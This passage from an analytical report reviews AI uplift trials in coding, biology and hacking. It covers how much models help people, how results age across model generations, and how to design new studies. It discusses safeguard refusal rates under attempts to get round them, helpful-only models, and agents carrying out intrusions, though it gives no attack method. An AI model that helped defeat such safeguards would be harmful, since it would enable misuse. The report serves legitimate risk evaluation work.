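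These teams weren't randomly assigned, so the elite teams with AI may have been better to begin with. Both patterns could also be true, depending on the task. Novices have the most to gain on an easy task because experts succeed at it anyway. On a hard task, a novice with a 2025 model may still fail while an expert gets past the step that was blocking her. A model that can finish the hard task alone would remove much of the expert's advantage.

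### From unaided success to uplift

A simple calculation shows what unaided success implies about uplift. Let p be a person's chance of completing a task without AI, a the model's chance of completing it alone, and c the chance that the person gets the model working on it at all, despite refusals, cost and setup. If she leaves the work to the model when she can and otherwise does as well as before, her chance of success with AI is c × a + (1 − c) × p. Subtracting p gives:

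uplift = c × (a − p)

The figures in this table are invented.

| User | p | a | c | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, unrestricted model | 2% | 90% | 100% | 88 points |
| Skilled person, unrestricted model | 60% | 90% | 100% | 30 points |
| Novice, strong safeguards | 2% | 90% | 10% | 9 points |
| Skilled person, strong safeguards | 60% | 90% | 10% | 3 points |

With an unrestricted model, both users succeed 90 per cent of the time, so skill no longer affects the result and the novice has the larger uplift. With strong safeguards, skill matters again. AISI's tests estimate a on a particular network but do not estimate c, and Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

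The formula can be wrong in either direction, because people using a model also affect the result. They may steer the model past an obstacle, as some of Yu and colleagues' participants did, or reject its correct answers, as novices did in the computer-based biology study.

Safeguards should lower c for the newest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. But real attempts are not independent, and a whole attack may need many successful requests. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

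A developer cannot enforce such limits on a model that people have downloaded. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautioned that this finding did not predict whether open models would match the later jumps in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, safeguards on the leading models would only delay wide access to an ability by months.

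### Whether hacking resembles coding or biology

In both RAND's trial and the laboratory trial, AI seemed to help novices get started, but few people finished. The results may be similar because participants in both had to turn a chatbot's advice into actions.

An agent can do most of that work itself on a computer, where it can try something, see the result within seconds and try again. Laboratory novices who followed bad advice could lose days before noticing the mistake, and no coding agent could handle the cells for them. Hacking is much closer to coding than to laboratory work in this respect, and RAND's re-test suggests how quickly a result from chatbots can go out of date once models can carry out the steps themselves.

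A failed intrusion into a real organisation may alert somebody who shuts the attacker out, whereas a programmer whose test fails loses only a minute. If each attempt carried a 5 per cent chance of detection, an attacker who needed 20 attempts would go unnoticed only 36 per cent of the time. AISI's ranges have not penalised models for setting off alerts, so in this respect they resemble coding more closely than real attacks do.

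Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out any help that AI gives defenders, and call for exercises in which skilled defenders can detect and counter the attacker. Such exercises would cost more, and their results would depend on how good the defenders were.

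## How far results carry across domains and model generations

Coding, biology and cybersecurity each have at least one trial in which AI helped people a great deal and at least one in which it made no clear difference or slowed them down. The table lists the main trials. Some of the intervals were converted or estimated from published figures.

| Domain and study | Participants | Models | Data collected | Published | Outcome | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
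|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: Peng and colleagues | 95 freelance programmers | Copilot | May–Jun 2022 | 2023 | Time to write a web server | 56% less time (21% to 89% less) |
| Coding: Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | Copilot | Sept 2022 – Dec 2023 | Jun 2025 | Pull requests per week | 26% more (6% to 46% more) |
| Coding: Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Feb–Jun 2025 | Jul 2025 | Time per task | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
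| Coding: METR (2026) | 10 of the same developers | Late-2025 tools | From Aug 2025 | Feb 2026 | Time per task | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| Biology, attack planning: Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Two chatbots | Summer 2023 | 2024 | Plan score, 1 to 9 | 0.2 points lower (1.2 lower to 0.8 higher) |
| Biology, on a computer: Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others | 2025 | Feb 2026 | Accuracy | About 3.5 times as high (2.4 to 5.3) |
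| Biology, in a laboratory: Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and others | Jun–Aug 2025 | Feb 2026 | Completing three core tasks | 0.79 times as likely (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hacking: Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical users | o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others | Sept 2025 – Jan 2026 | May 2026 | Completing the easiest attack | 18 points higher among novices (not significant) |
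| Hacking: Yu and colleagues | 40 people with experience of penetration testing | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | Nov 2026 | Getting results inside the internal network | 4.3 times as likely (1.5 to 13) |

The domain alone is therefore a poor guide to how much AI will help. The models' age could account for some of the differences, since the oldest and newest in the table are about four years apart.

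### How far the frontier has moved

Trials take so long that the models they test are usually out of date when the results appear. A team of four spent more than a year on the laboratory trial, according to Righetti's account for METR, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

To see how far a tested model has fallen behind, we need a scale that covers old and new models alike. A single benchmark rarely works, because old models score near zero on hard tests and new ones score near 100 per cent on easy tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark, so that the expected score is:

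score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The next table applies Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 to three trials. It uses the highest-scoring main model in each trial, but leaves out GPT-5 in the laboratory trial because participants had it only for the last two weeks.

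| Trial | Model and release date | Results published | Delay | Model's ECI | Best ECI at publication | Best ECI by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first coding trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | Jul 2025 | 4 to 5 months | 141.8 | 147.5 | 162.5 |
| Laboratory trial | o3, 16 Apr 2025 | 18 Feb 2026 | 10 months | 147.1 | 156.2 | 162.5 |
| RAND's hacking trial | GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 10 months | 150.0 | 161.7 | 162.5 |

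The delays are longer for the older models in each trial. RAND's results appeared 15 months after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which some participants could use.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the model tested in a trial published after a ten-month delay is typically about 12 points behind the best one. METR published its first trial sooner, when the main model it tested was only about 6 points behind. By September 2026 that gap had grown to 21 points, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

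When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete alone. If that still holds, the best models available when RAND published its hacking trial could complete tasks about five times as long as the best model in the trial could.

Hacking ability may improve at a different pace from other abilities. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months, so estimates of how quickly results go out of date can themselves need revising within a few months.

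Small differences on the index mean little because scores shift whenever Epoch AI adds data. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 161.0 in an earlier version and 162.5 in September. The index measures benchmark performance, which is only indirect evidence of how much a model helps its users.

### Explanations for the differences between domains

Differences in model generation cannot explain all the differences between trials. Participants could use o3 and Gemini 2.5 models in the computer-based biology study, the laboratory trial and RAND's hacking trial, but only the computer-based biology study found a large and statistically significant benefit. Chance and low completion rates may explain some of this difference, but the tasks, users and measurements probably matter too.

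One possible cause is automatic checking. It lets programmers and hackers correct mistakes quickly, and it helps companies train models because a computer can reward correct answers without a human marker. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen the same acceleration. The fourth measure, based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, so automatic checking was evidently not enough by itself.

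The pattern among people is similar. Zhang and colleagues found their largest gap on a programming task, where novices averaged 78 per cent with AI and 17 per cent without it. METR's first trial also involved programming, but the code had to run, satisfy reviewers and fit unwritten facts about the project. Automatic checking probably helps most when it covers nearly everything that matters.

Physical work is an obvious reason for the gap between the two biology studies, but it does not explain why AI helped more clearly with cell culture than with cloning. Comparing those two tasks also does not isolate the effect of physical skill, because Hong and colleagues released tasks at different times and let participants choose which to attempt. Different people may therefore have worked on each task, and for different amounts of time.

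Refusals cannot explain why laboratory novices gained less from AI than novices working at a computer. The laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, and its main result was close to no effect. In the computer-based study, the models had their usual safeguards, and AI helped a great deal. Refusals may well have reduced uplift in RAND's hacking trial, where half the AI users had at least one request refused.

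The effect of users' skill is less clear. Becker and colleagues cite several studies in which AI helped less experienced workers more, and the results of RAND's hacking trial tended in the same direction. But in OpenAI's biology trial and the Hack The Box contest, the more skilled participants gained more. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect on cell culture depended on participants' earlier experience with biology (p = 0.27) or language models (p = 0.12), though a trial of 153 people could easily miss such a difference.

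People who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had higher odds of succeeding at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.95 in the internet group and 1.84 in the AI group. Only the internet group's ratio was statistically significant, but the two are too similar to suggest that AI made reasoning ability less important.

The choice of endpoint has the clearest effect, because researchers can compare endpoints within a single trial. In the laboratory, slightly fewer people completed the core sequence with AI than without it, but most of the intermediate steps were reached by more people with AI. Hong and colleagues had also set a milestone for each task in advance, and the AI group did better on all of them except the one for virus production. It did slightly worse on that milestone, even though more of its members went on to produce the virus. The people, models and eight-week period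 were the same for every endpoint, so whether AI appeared to help depended partly on which result the researchers had chosen as the main one.

### Comparisons that isolate one factor

Most pairs of trials differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2026 pilot: Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 | The model | Task and time limit, with random assignment |
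| Laboratory trial: final success and intermediate steps | The endpoint | People, models and time |
| Anthropic's virology protocol: Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | The model, the participants and possibly refusals | Task, deadline and control group |
| METR's two developer trials | Models, agent tools, experience with AI, pay and choice of tasks | Basic method and ten developers |
| Biology on a computer and in a laboratory | Task, physical work, time allowed, safeguards and endpoint | Model generation, with novices in both |
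| RAND's hacking trial and re-test | Models, agent tools and the person's role | The challenges |
| OpenAI's biology trial: experts and students | Skill and refusals | The questions |

METR's pilot is the cleanest comparison of two models, but every participant had AI. None of these comparisons includes two generations of models and a no-AI condition in the same trial, so the evidence that uplift has grown comes from comparisons in which something besides the model also changed.

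In RAND's re-test, Sperisen and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which score 152.2 and 155.0 on the index. GPT-5, the best model in the original trial, scores 150.0. A rise of 2 to 5 points looks small beside a change from almost universal failure on the harder challenges to success on all of them. This suggests that running the models as agents mattered a great deal, although hacking ability may have improved faster than the general index.

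It is also risky to apply a result from one company's model to another company's model of about the same age. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but they point out that nobody outside the companies knew how o4-mini would have performed in Anthropic's trial of planning to acquire a biological weapon.

### The argument against generalising

The case against applying old results to new models has four premises:

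1. A trial measures the effect of particular models and tools on particular people at a particular time.
2. Models, tools and people's skill with them have changed a lot since most of the trials.
3. When a task has many necessary steps, a moderate improvement at each step can greatly increase how many people finish.
4. A low success rate does not reveal how close people were to succeeding.

Therefore, a newer model could have a larger effect than an older one, even if the older model's effect was close to zero.

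This conclusion is only that an old result cannot rule out a large effect today. Someone who accepts it can still think that the newest models help very little with a given task.

The first premise is true of any experiment, but it matters more for AI because conditions change so quickly. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) list changing baselines and users who become more proficient alongside the technology among the threats to generalising. The index supports the part of the second premise that concerns models. The fourth premise is the most open to challenge, since a trial that records intermediate steps does give some idea of where people got stuck.

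Researchers who ran these trials accept much of the argument. METR acknowledged from the start that later models might speed up the same developers. Hong and colleagues said their results might not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models, partly because people will get better at using AI and build tools on top of it.

### Ten steps in a row

A simple calculation supports the third premise. Suppose a task has n necessary steps and a person succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of finishing is then p^n. With ten steps, 2.8 per cent of people finish if the success rate per step is 70 per cent, 10.7 per cent finish if it is 80 per cent, and 34.9 per cent finish if it is 90 per cent. Raising the success rate per step from 70 to 90 per cent therefore multiplies the number of people who finish by about 12.

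Suppose that people without AI succeed at 65 per cent of steps, and 1.3 per cent of them finish. A researcher runs a trial with 77 people in each group, about the size of the laboratory trial. If AI raises success to 70 per cent per step, on average one person will finish without AI and two will finish with it. The researcher will almost certainly report no significant effect, although AI has doubled the chance of finishing. If later models raise success to 80 and then 90 per cent per step, an average of 8 and then 27 people in the AI group would finish, an increase that the researcher could not have predicted from the first result.

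Real steps are not independent, because someone who is good at one step is often good at the next. The laboratory trial allows a rough check. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and cloning had completed the core sequence. If those two successes had been independent, about 1.7 people in the internet group and 2.2 in the AI group would have completed it. The actual numbers were five and four. Although these numbers are small, the same people seem to have tended to succeed at both, partly because anyone who left the trial early counted as failing everything.

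If half the users succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent, the average is still 70 per cent, but 17 per cent of all users now finish, nearly all from the stronger half. If better models cut everyone's original failure rate by a third, the average success per step rises to 80 per cent, and if later models cut it by two thirds, the average rises to 90 per cent.

The last column of the table goes back to ten independent steps but adds an eleventh that the model cannot help with, such as getting hold of a restricted material. Only 5 per cent of people succeed at the eleventh step, whichever model they use.

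| Average success per step | Ten independent steps | Ten steps, users of unequal skill | Ten independent steps and one fixed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 44% | 1.7% |

Progress is smoother when users differ in skill. The share of people who finish rises about 2.5-fold from the first row to the last, instead of 12-fold. A trial of the first model would also have been more informative, because plenty of people would have finished. A sudden jump is most likely when even the strongest users fail at several steps.

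Better models still multiply the chance of finishing by about 12, but the fixed step keeps that chance from exceeding 5 per cent, even with a perfect model. Progress therefore looks rapid when measured by relative uplift, although few additional attackers succeed.

Such a bottleneck is less reassuring if people can retry. If the 5 per cent is the chance of success on each attempt, and AI makes the other ten steps quick and cheap, someone who reaches the last step 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting past it at least once. Retrying does not help if the figure instead means that 95 per cent of people have no access to a laboratory.

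Steps that AI cannot speed up also limit time savings. If waiting for cells to grow takes up 60 per cent of a project's time, an AI that made everything else instantaneous would shorten the project by only 40 per cent.

### Reasons to give older results some weight

The ten-step calculation depends on improvement at every step, which better models may not bring. People who doubt that language models greatly increase biological risk cite the need for hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg note that such a laboratory is expensive to set up and hard to acquire without attracting attention. A new model that scores higher on a benchmark does not necessarily remove either obstacle.

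Ho and Berg think these objections have some force but may be overstated. Expert virologists do not seem to consider a lack of hands-on skill a much greater barrier than others, and many people already have access to laboratories. Lack of equipment is therefore a strong barrier for a random novice but a weak one for a biology student. The laboratory trial gave every participant a stocked laboratory, so it cannot show how many people would be stopped by not having one.

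Models with higher benchmark scores have also failed to provide the uplift many people expected. In the laboratory trial, AI increased the number of novices who succeeded by far less than forecasters had predicted. Ho and Berg argue that low benchmark scores are more informative than high ones, since a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to help much. A model with a high score may help a lot or hardly at all. A rise of 15 points on the index therefore shows that an old result may be out of date, but it doesn't show that uplift has grown.

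In Anthropic's trials, measured performance did not always follow the index. Opus 4.6 scores 5 points higher on the index than Opus 4.5, yet biologists using it made one more critical failure on average in their virology protocols. Opus 4 scores less than a point above Sonnet 4, but people planning how to acquire a weapon averaged 63 per cent with Opus 4 and 42 per cent with Sonnet 4. The groups were so small that chance may explain much of this, but the index would still have been a poor predictor of either result.

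Dismissing old evidence is also impractical. Every trial of a frontier model soon becomes a trial of an older one, so if old results counted for nothing, decision-makers would have only benchmarks and expert opinion, which have been wrong too. It is more sensible to widen the range of plausible effects as models improve, and to widen it more where AI can carry out the whole task than where it can only give advice. After the laboratory trial, it would be reasonable to doubt that a slightly better chatbot would let most novices complete the core sequence. But after RAND's hacking trial, it would have been a mistake to extend that doubt to an agent that could run the attack itself.

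### What probably carries over

Self-reports are likely to remain unreliable, because people using better models still cannot see what they would have achieved without AI. The problem also extends beyond METR's developers. Zhang and colleagues found that when novices with AI said they were 100 per cent confident in an answer, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. Equally confident novices without AI did worse, at 35 per cent.

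People may also misjudge how AI helps them. Zhang and colleagues' participants most often named explanations and finding information as the most useful kinds of help, and only 12 per cent named catching errors. But the changes in their written answers suggest that correcting major errors improved their results more. Feelings are also a poor guide to how much AI helps. Zhang and colleagues detected more frustration in the answers of people using AI, even though those people were more accurate.

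But the size and direction of the bias may change. In the laboratory, people using AI became less convinced over time that it was helping, the opposite of what excessive enthusiasm would produce. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a developer from METR's study wrote that he could believe AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but found that much harder to believe of the newer models. He may be right, but his account is also a self-report.

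Bottlenecks found with older models carry over to newer ones to the extent that they had causes other than poor information. A bottleneck caused by bad advice can disappear with the next model, as may already have happened with the cloning task. In coding, human review is likely to remain a constraint as long as companies require it.

Effect sizes measured with older models do not carry over to newer ones. For example, the average of METR's 19 per cent slowdown in early 2025 and the 18 per cent time saving in late 2025 would not be accurate for either period.

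Upper bounds are even easier to misuse, because they can be mistaken for limits on what AI can do. Hong and colleagues conclude from their statistical model that any increase in success from AI on a typical laboratory task is probably no more than 2.6-fold. That bound applies to novices who had eight weeks, a stocked laboratory and mid-2025 models. It also depends on how well those novices used the models, so people with more practice might exceed it with the same models.

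A positive result is more likely than a null one to hold for newer models. If mid-2025 models could help novices answer difficult virology questions, newer models can almost certainly provide at least as much information when they don't refuse. Measured uplift could still fall because developers make their models refuse more requests or because the control arm's search engine starts giving better answers.

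## Designing an uplift study for the newest models

Because effect sizes go out of date, anyone who needs a current figure for uplift has to run a new study. Coding, hacking and biology need separate studies because people have to do different things with a model's output in each. Luca Righetti, who drew lessons from the laboratory trial for METR, thinks a trial in one domain is informative about others, because models' benchmark scores in different domains tend to rise together. But similar scores do not guarantee similar uplift, since the two studies of biology novices used nearly the same models and got very different results.

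Even a separate study for each domain would leave gaps. One of the 16 practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that researchers must narrow misuse down to a few routes before they can study it. Finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others.

The interviewees described ten kinds of problem. The table pairs each with the main remedies they proposed.

| Problem | Proposed remedies |
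|---|---|
| The study answers a different question from the one decision-makers have | Ask decision-makers and specialists beforehand what a result would mean |
| The tasks are unrealistic or cover too few routes | Build shared libraries of tasks and score each stage separately |
| Nobody agrees on what the control group may use | Adopt standard control conditions for common settings |
| The right people are rare, expensive or impossible to recruit | Study phased product releases, which already include real users |
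| Participants differ in their skill with AI | Measure the skill, train everyone, or randomise within skill levels |
| The model changes during the study | Get the developer to guarantee a fixed version |
| The control group uses AI, or the groups share what they learn | Block websites, keep the groups apart, and let people admit to cheating without penalty |
| Participants know whether they have AI, which affects their expectations | Hide the groups from graders and analysts |
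| Reports leave out important details | Give trusted readers access to the sensitive parts |
| Results are hard to compare across models and years | Use shared tasks and state the point of comparison |

None of these remedies is free. Shared tasks, for example, might lead researchers to settle on what is easy to measure.

### Whose uplift to measure

According to the same interviewee, people who commission uplift studies often confuse how well people can use AI now with how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. Researchers can narrow the gap by choosing skilled users or training participants for longer.

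Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were meant to help people understand worst-case misuse. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they rely on students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ. Budgets also limit who takes part. One interviewee studying legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

The laboratory trial covered only novices. Righetti argues that researchers should start piloting trials with experts, since some of the most serious threats involve expert teams working on new weapons. Such trials are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is hard to define for research that has never been done, and the work needs closer oversight.

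A trial with novices and experts should give both groups the same version of the model. OpenAI's biology trial did not, so its results cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals.

### Which step to test

Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, the steps where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Finding them takes detailed records, because one task can involve several steps. In the laboratory trial's cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list of 17, pick a method for joining them, and do the work by hand.

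The success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41 per cent, which is higher than the original analysis suggested. In that analysis, only 12 of the 56 people with AI who had requested the correct materials completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks, they found that many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 in 29 is 41 per cent.

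Sixty people with AI requested materials for the task. If better advice had led all of them to the right pieces and method, and 41 per cent had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. A new trial could test this by giving the correct choice to a random half of the participants. If many more people in that half finished than in the other, choosing the DNA was the bottleneck, and a model that chooses correctly should provide uplift.

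### Public or helpful-only model

A trial of the public version of a model, with its safeguards on, estimates what ordinary users can do with it, so it suits decisions about whether the existing safeguards are adequate. A trial of a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse requests, gives a better idea of what would happen if someone got round the safeguards or stole the model. That makes it more useful for deciding how strong the safeguards need to be.

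A trial that gives one group the model with safeguards and another group the model without them could also measure how much the safeguards reduce uplift, which RAND's hacking trial could not do. Outside researchers need the developer's cooperation to get a version without safeguards. That version may also have other faults, as Anthropic suspected of the early version of Mythos 5.1 that its experts tested.

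### What the control group may use

Ordinary search engines now include AI, so "internet only" can describe several conditions. If the control group has no AI at all, the trial measures what AI adds to older tools. If the control group has ordinary search with its AI features, the trial measures what the new model adds to what people already have. A third option is to give the control group a freely downloadable model, which nobody can withdraw, and measure what the newest model adds to it.

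The second or third comparison is usually more relevant to a decision about releasing one more model. But either could hide a gradual rise in people's ability, which one interviewee compared to slowly boiling a frog. A study should therefore report each group's success rate as well as the difference between groups. If the budget allows, it should also keep a group without any AI to measure the total effect.

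Keeping AI out is possible in a supervised laboratory. Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops that they could use only during study hours. They blocked language models on the devices and the network, as well as email and messaging. In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI for the study. Excluding these four did not change any of the conclusions.

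Keeping the control group from using AI is much harder when participants work at home. Paying for good results makes participants more like determined attackers, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

### How much training to give

Participants in the laboratory trial took a short course on language models, but not all of them became skilled users. This is one reason Righetti thinks trials may underestimate a model's real-world effect.

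Training users may matter less with newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle poorly written questions much better than mid-2025 models did. To measure how much training still matters, researchers could randomly assign both AI access and the length of training. A group with AI and several weeks of practice would represent future users better than one with only an afternoon's course. The control group would also need the extra training, or at least an activity that takes as long, because otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of AI with the effect of extra attention.

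### Bridging arms

Suppose a trial finds more uplift than a similar one did two years earlier. The newer model may be better, but the participants may also have learned to use AI, or the tasks may suit AI better. A bridging arm, a group that uses the older model in the newer trial, helps separate these explanations. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | No AI | Older model | Newer model |
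|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 10% | 15% | – |
| Second trial | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The bridging arm shows that the older model's uplift grew from 5 to 10 percentage points, so something other than the model accounts for a third of the total growth from 5 to 20 points. Without that arm, we might credit the newer model with all 15 points of growth.

However, the conclusion depends on the measure. The older model made success 1.5 times as likely in both trials, so by risk ratio the whole change came from the newer model. Researchers should choose a measure before they see the results.

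METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 is close to this design, but it had no group without AI. METR's second developer trial had such a group, but none using the older models. A group using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have shown how much of the apparent change came from newer models rather than from practice, better tools or different tasks.

A bridging arm also reduces the problem of participants' expectations, because researchers can often hide which model people are using, even though they can't hide whether people have AI at all.

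A bridging arm is difficult in practice because developers retire old models and sometimes change a model without changing its name. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed that developers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, label every version of the model and the software around it, and let researchers use old versions in a secure setting. For a bridging arm, the guarantee of fixed versions would have to last until the next trial, which might be a year or more away.

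Researchers can avoid depending on the developer by including the same downloadable model in every trial and keeping a copy of it and the software used to run it. Because the model stays the same, any change in its effect between trials must come from the people, the tasks or the other conditions. The model need not be among the best of its time.

### How many people a trial needs

The laboratory trial was too small to detect a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent reliably. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

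n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the assumed effect is real.

With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.132, the top of the fraction is 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146), or about 1.38, and the bottom is 0.066², or about 0.00436. Dividing gives about 320 people per group, or 640 in total, more than four times as many as in the laboratory trial.

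If a tenth of the control group secretly used AI and did as well as the AI group, the control group's success rate would rise to about 7.3 per cent, and the trial would need even more people, about 400 per group.

Detecting a difference between two AI models can take even more people. Hong and colleagues estimate from a statistical model that mid-2025 AI made participants 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence, which would raise the rate from 6.6 to about 8.7 per cent. If a newer model raised it to 13.2 per cent, a trial would need about 750 people per group to detect the difference between the two. Righetti says that adding another model is straightforward once a trial has its participants. That is true if the AI group can choose from a longer list of models, but estimating each model's effect separately requires a group for each model.

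Large effects are much easier to detect. Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift a future trial might find. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 6.6 to 21.6 per cent takes about 80 people per group, almost exactly what the laboratory trial had. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. If fivefold means a rise from 6.6 to 33 per cent, about 30 to 40 people per group would be enough. A repeat of the same size with 2026 models could therefore detect the effects that would worry forecasters most, but would probably miss a doubling.

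### What milestones save and what they cost

A study can need fewer participants if it measures a milestone that more people reach. The cell culture figures in the table are the rates from the laboratory trial, and the other milestones are invented.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, if AI doubles completion | 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 200 |
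| Late milestone | 20% | 40% | 80 |
| Early milestone, large effect | 40% | 80% | 20 |
| Early milestone, small effect | 40% | 50% | 385 |

Measuring a more common outcome reduces the number of participants needed only if AI still has a fairly large effect on that outcome. A study of the milestone in the last row needs more participants than a study of the core sequence, even though six times as many people reach that milestone without AI as complete the core sequence.

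Milestones are also less relevant to the final danger. If RAND's hacking trial had stopped at the first questions in each attack, its results could have shown impressive uplift for novices, even though hardly anyone completed the harder attacks. Another risk is that people can reach a milestone without doing the step correctly. In the cloning task, the recount showed that people could reach the milestone for requesting the right DNA by requesting the wrong DNA.

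A good milestone is a step that people must complete to succeed, and researchers should check what participants actually did. They can also analyse progress through all the steps together, as Hong and colleagues did, but they should specify the method in advance. Researchers should still report the final success rate with its confidence interval, because readers concerned about completed attacks need to know how large an effect the trial could have missed.

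### Expense, delay and dangerous results

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for a leading virology benchmark and $2.9 million for a broader set of biology tests. Benchmarks are cheaper to reuse, but he notes models seem to beat most of them within months. At the laboratory trial's average cost per person, 640 participants would cost about $8 million, though the real figure should be lower because most costs are fixed.

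Righetti considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money. Much of the team's time went on designing tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting, and he expects a permanent team to work faster. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested piloting studies with AI agents, which could expose badly designed tasks or unintended shortcuts before people took part. The agents could not replace human participants, because they may behave quite differently.

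Companies usually leave only days or a few weeks between training a model and planning its release, so even a faster team could not finish an eight-week trial in that time. Righetti therefore proposes running detailed trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model. If evidence were needed constantly, a trial could keep recruiting new participants and observe them as models came out.

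This works only if a company can still act on a late result. It can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. For a downloadable model, the trial would have to come before release.

Safeguards take months to build too, so Righetti argues that companies should develop them before a trial shows an urgent need. He also recommends deciding beforehand which results would require using them, which would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

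Some findings are dangerous to publish, since a detailed account of where novices fail could help an attacker. Researchers can reduce the danger by testing a harmless substitute, as the laboratory trial did with its virus. Three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews were unlikely ever to be published, for security or commercial reasons. The interviewees suggested having advisory boards judge what is safe to release and giving fuller versions to selected readers. Security rarely justifies leaving out the number of participants, the time they had or the tools the control group could use.

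### When nobody will join the control group

Too few developers were willing to work without AI in the control group of METR's second developer trial, which undermined the trial. This is mainly a problem for coding, where people already depend on AI for their daily work. The laboratory trial recruited 153 novices without this problem, although students may become less willing to work without AI as they use it more.

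METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Someone who would refuse to give up AI for months might agree to do so for a day. But a one-day task leaves out most of what makes a large project difficult. METR also considered assigning each developer to use AI for all their tasks or for none. That would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would discourage even more people from joining and make the results less precise.

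Another suggestion is to give every participant the same task, as in METR's 2026 pilot, so that participants can't hold tasks back. A few fixed tasks of different kinds would be better than one, because a model can be unusually good at the one task researchers choose.

Researchers can also use changes in access that would have happened anyway. One interviewee thought companies and academics were missing an opportunity to do this, since companies often release products to some users before others.

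An abrupt change of this kind happened on 12 June 2026, when a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5. Until access returned on 1 July, developers who had used it in Claude Code mostly went back to Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) describes an analysis by Yining Hua of Harvard, which found that these developers got work merged at almost the same rate as before. Five model upgrades during 2026 did not reliably increase merged work either. Starting to use a coding agent had a much larger effect.

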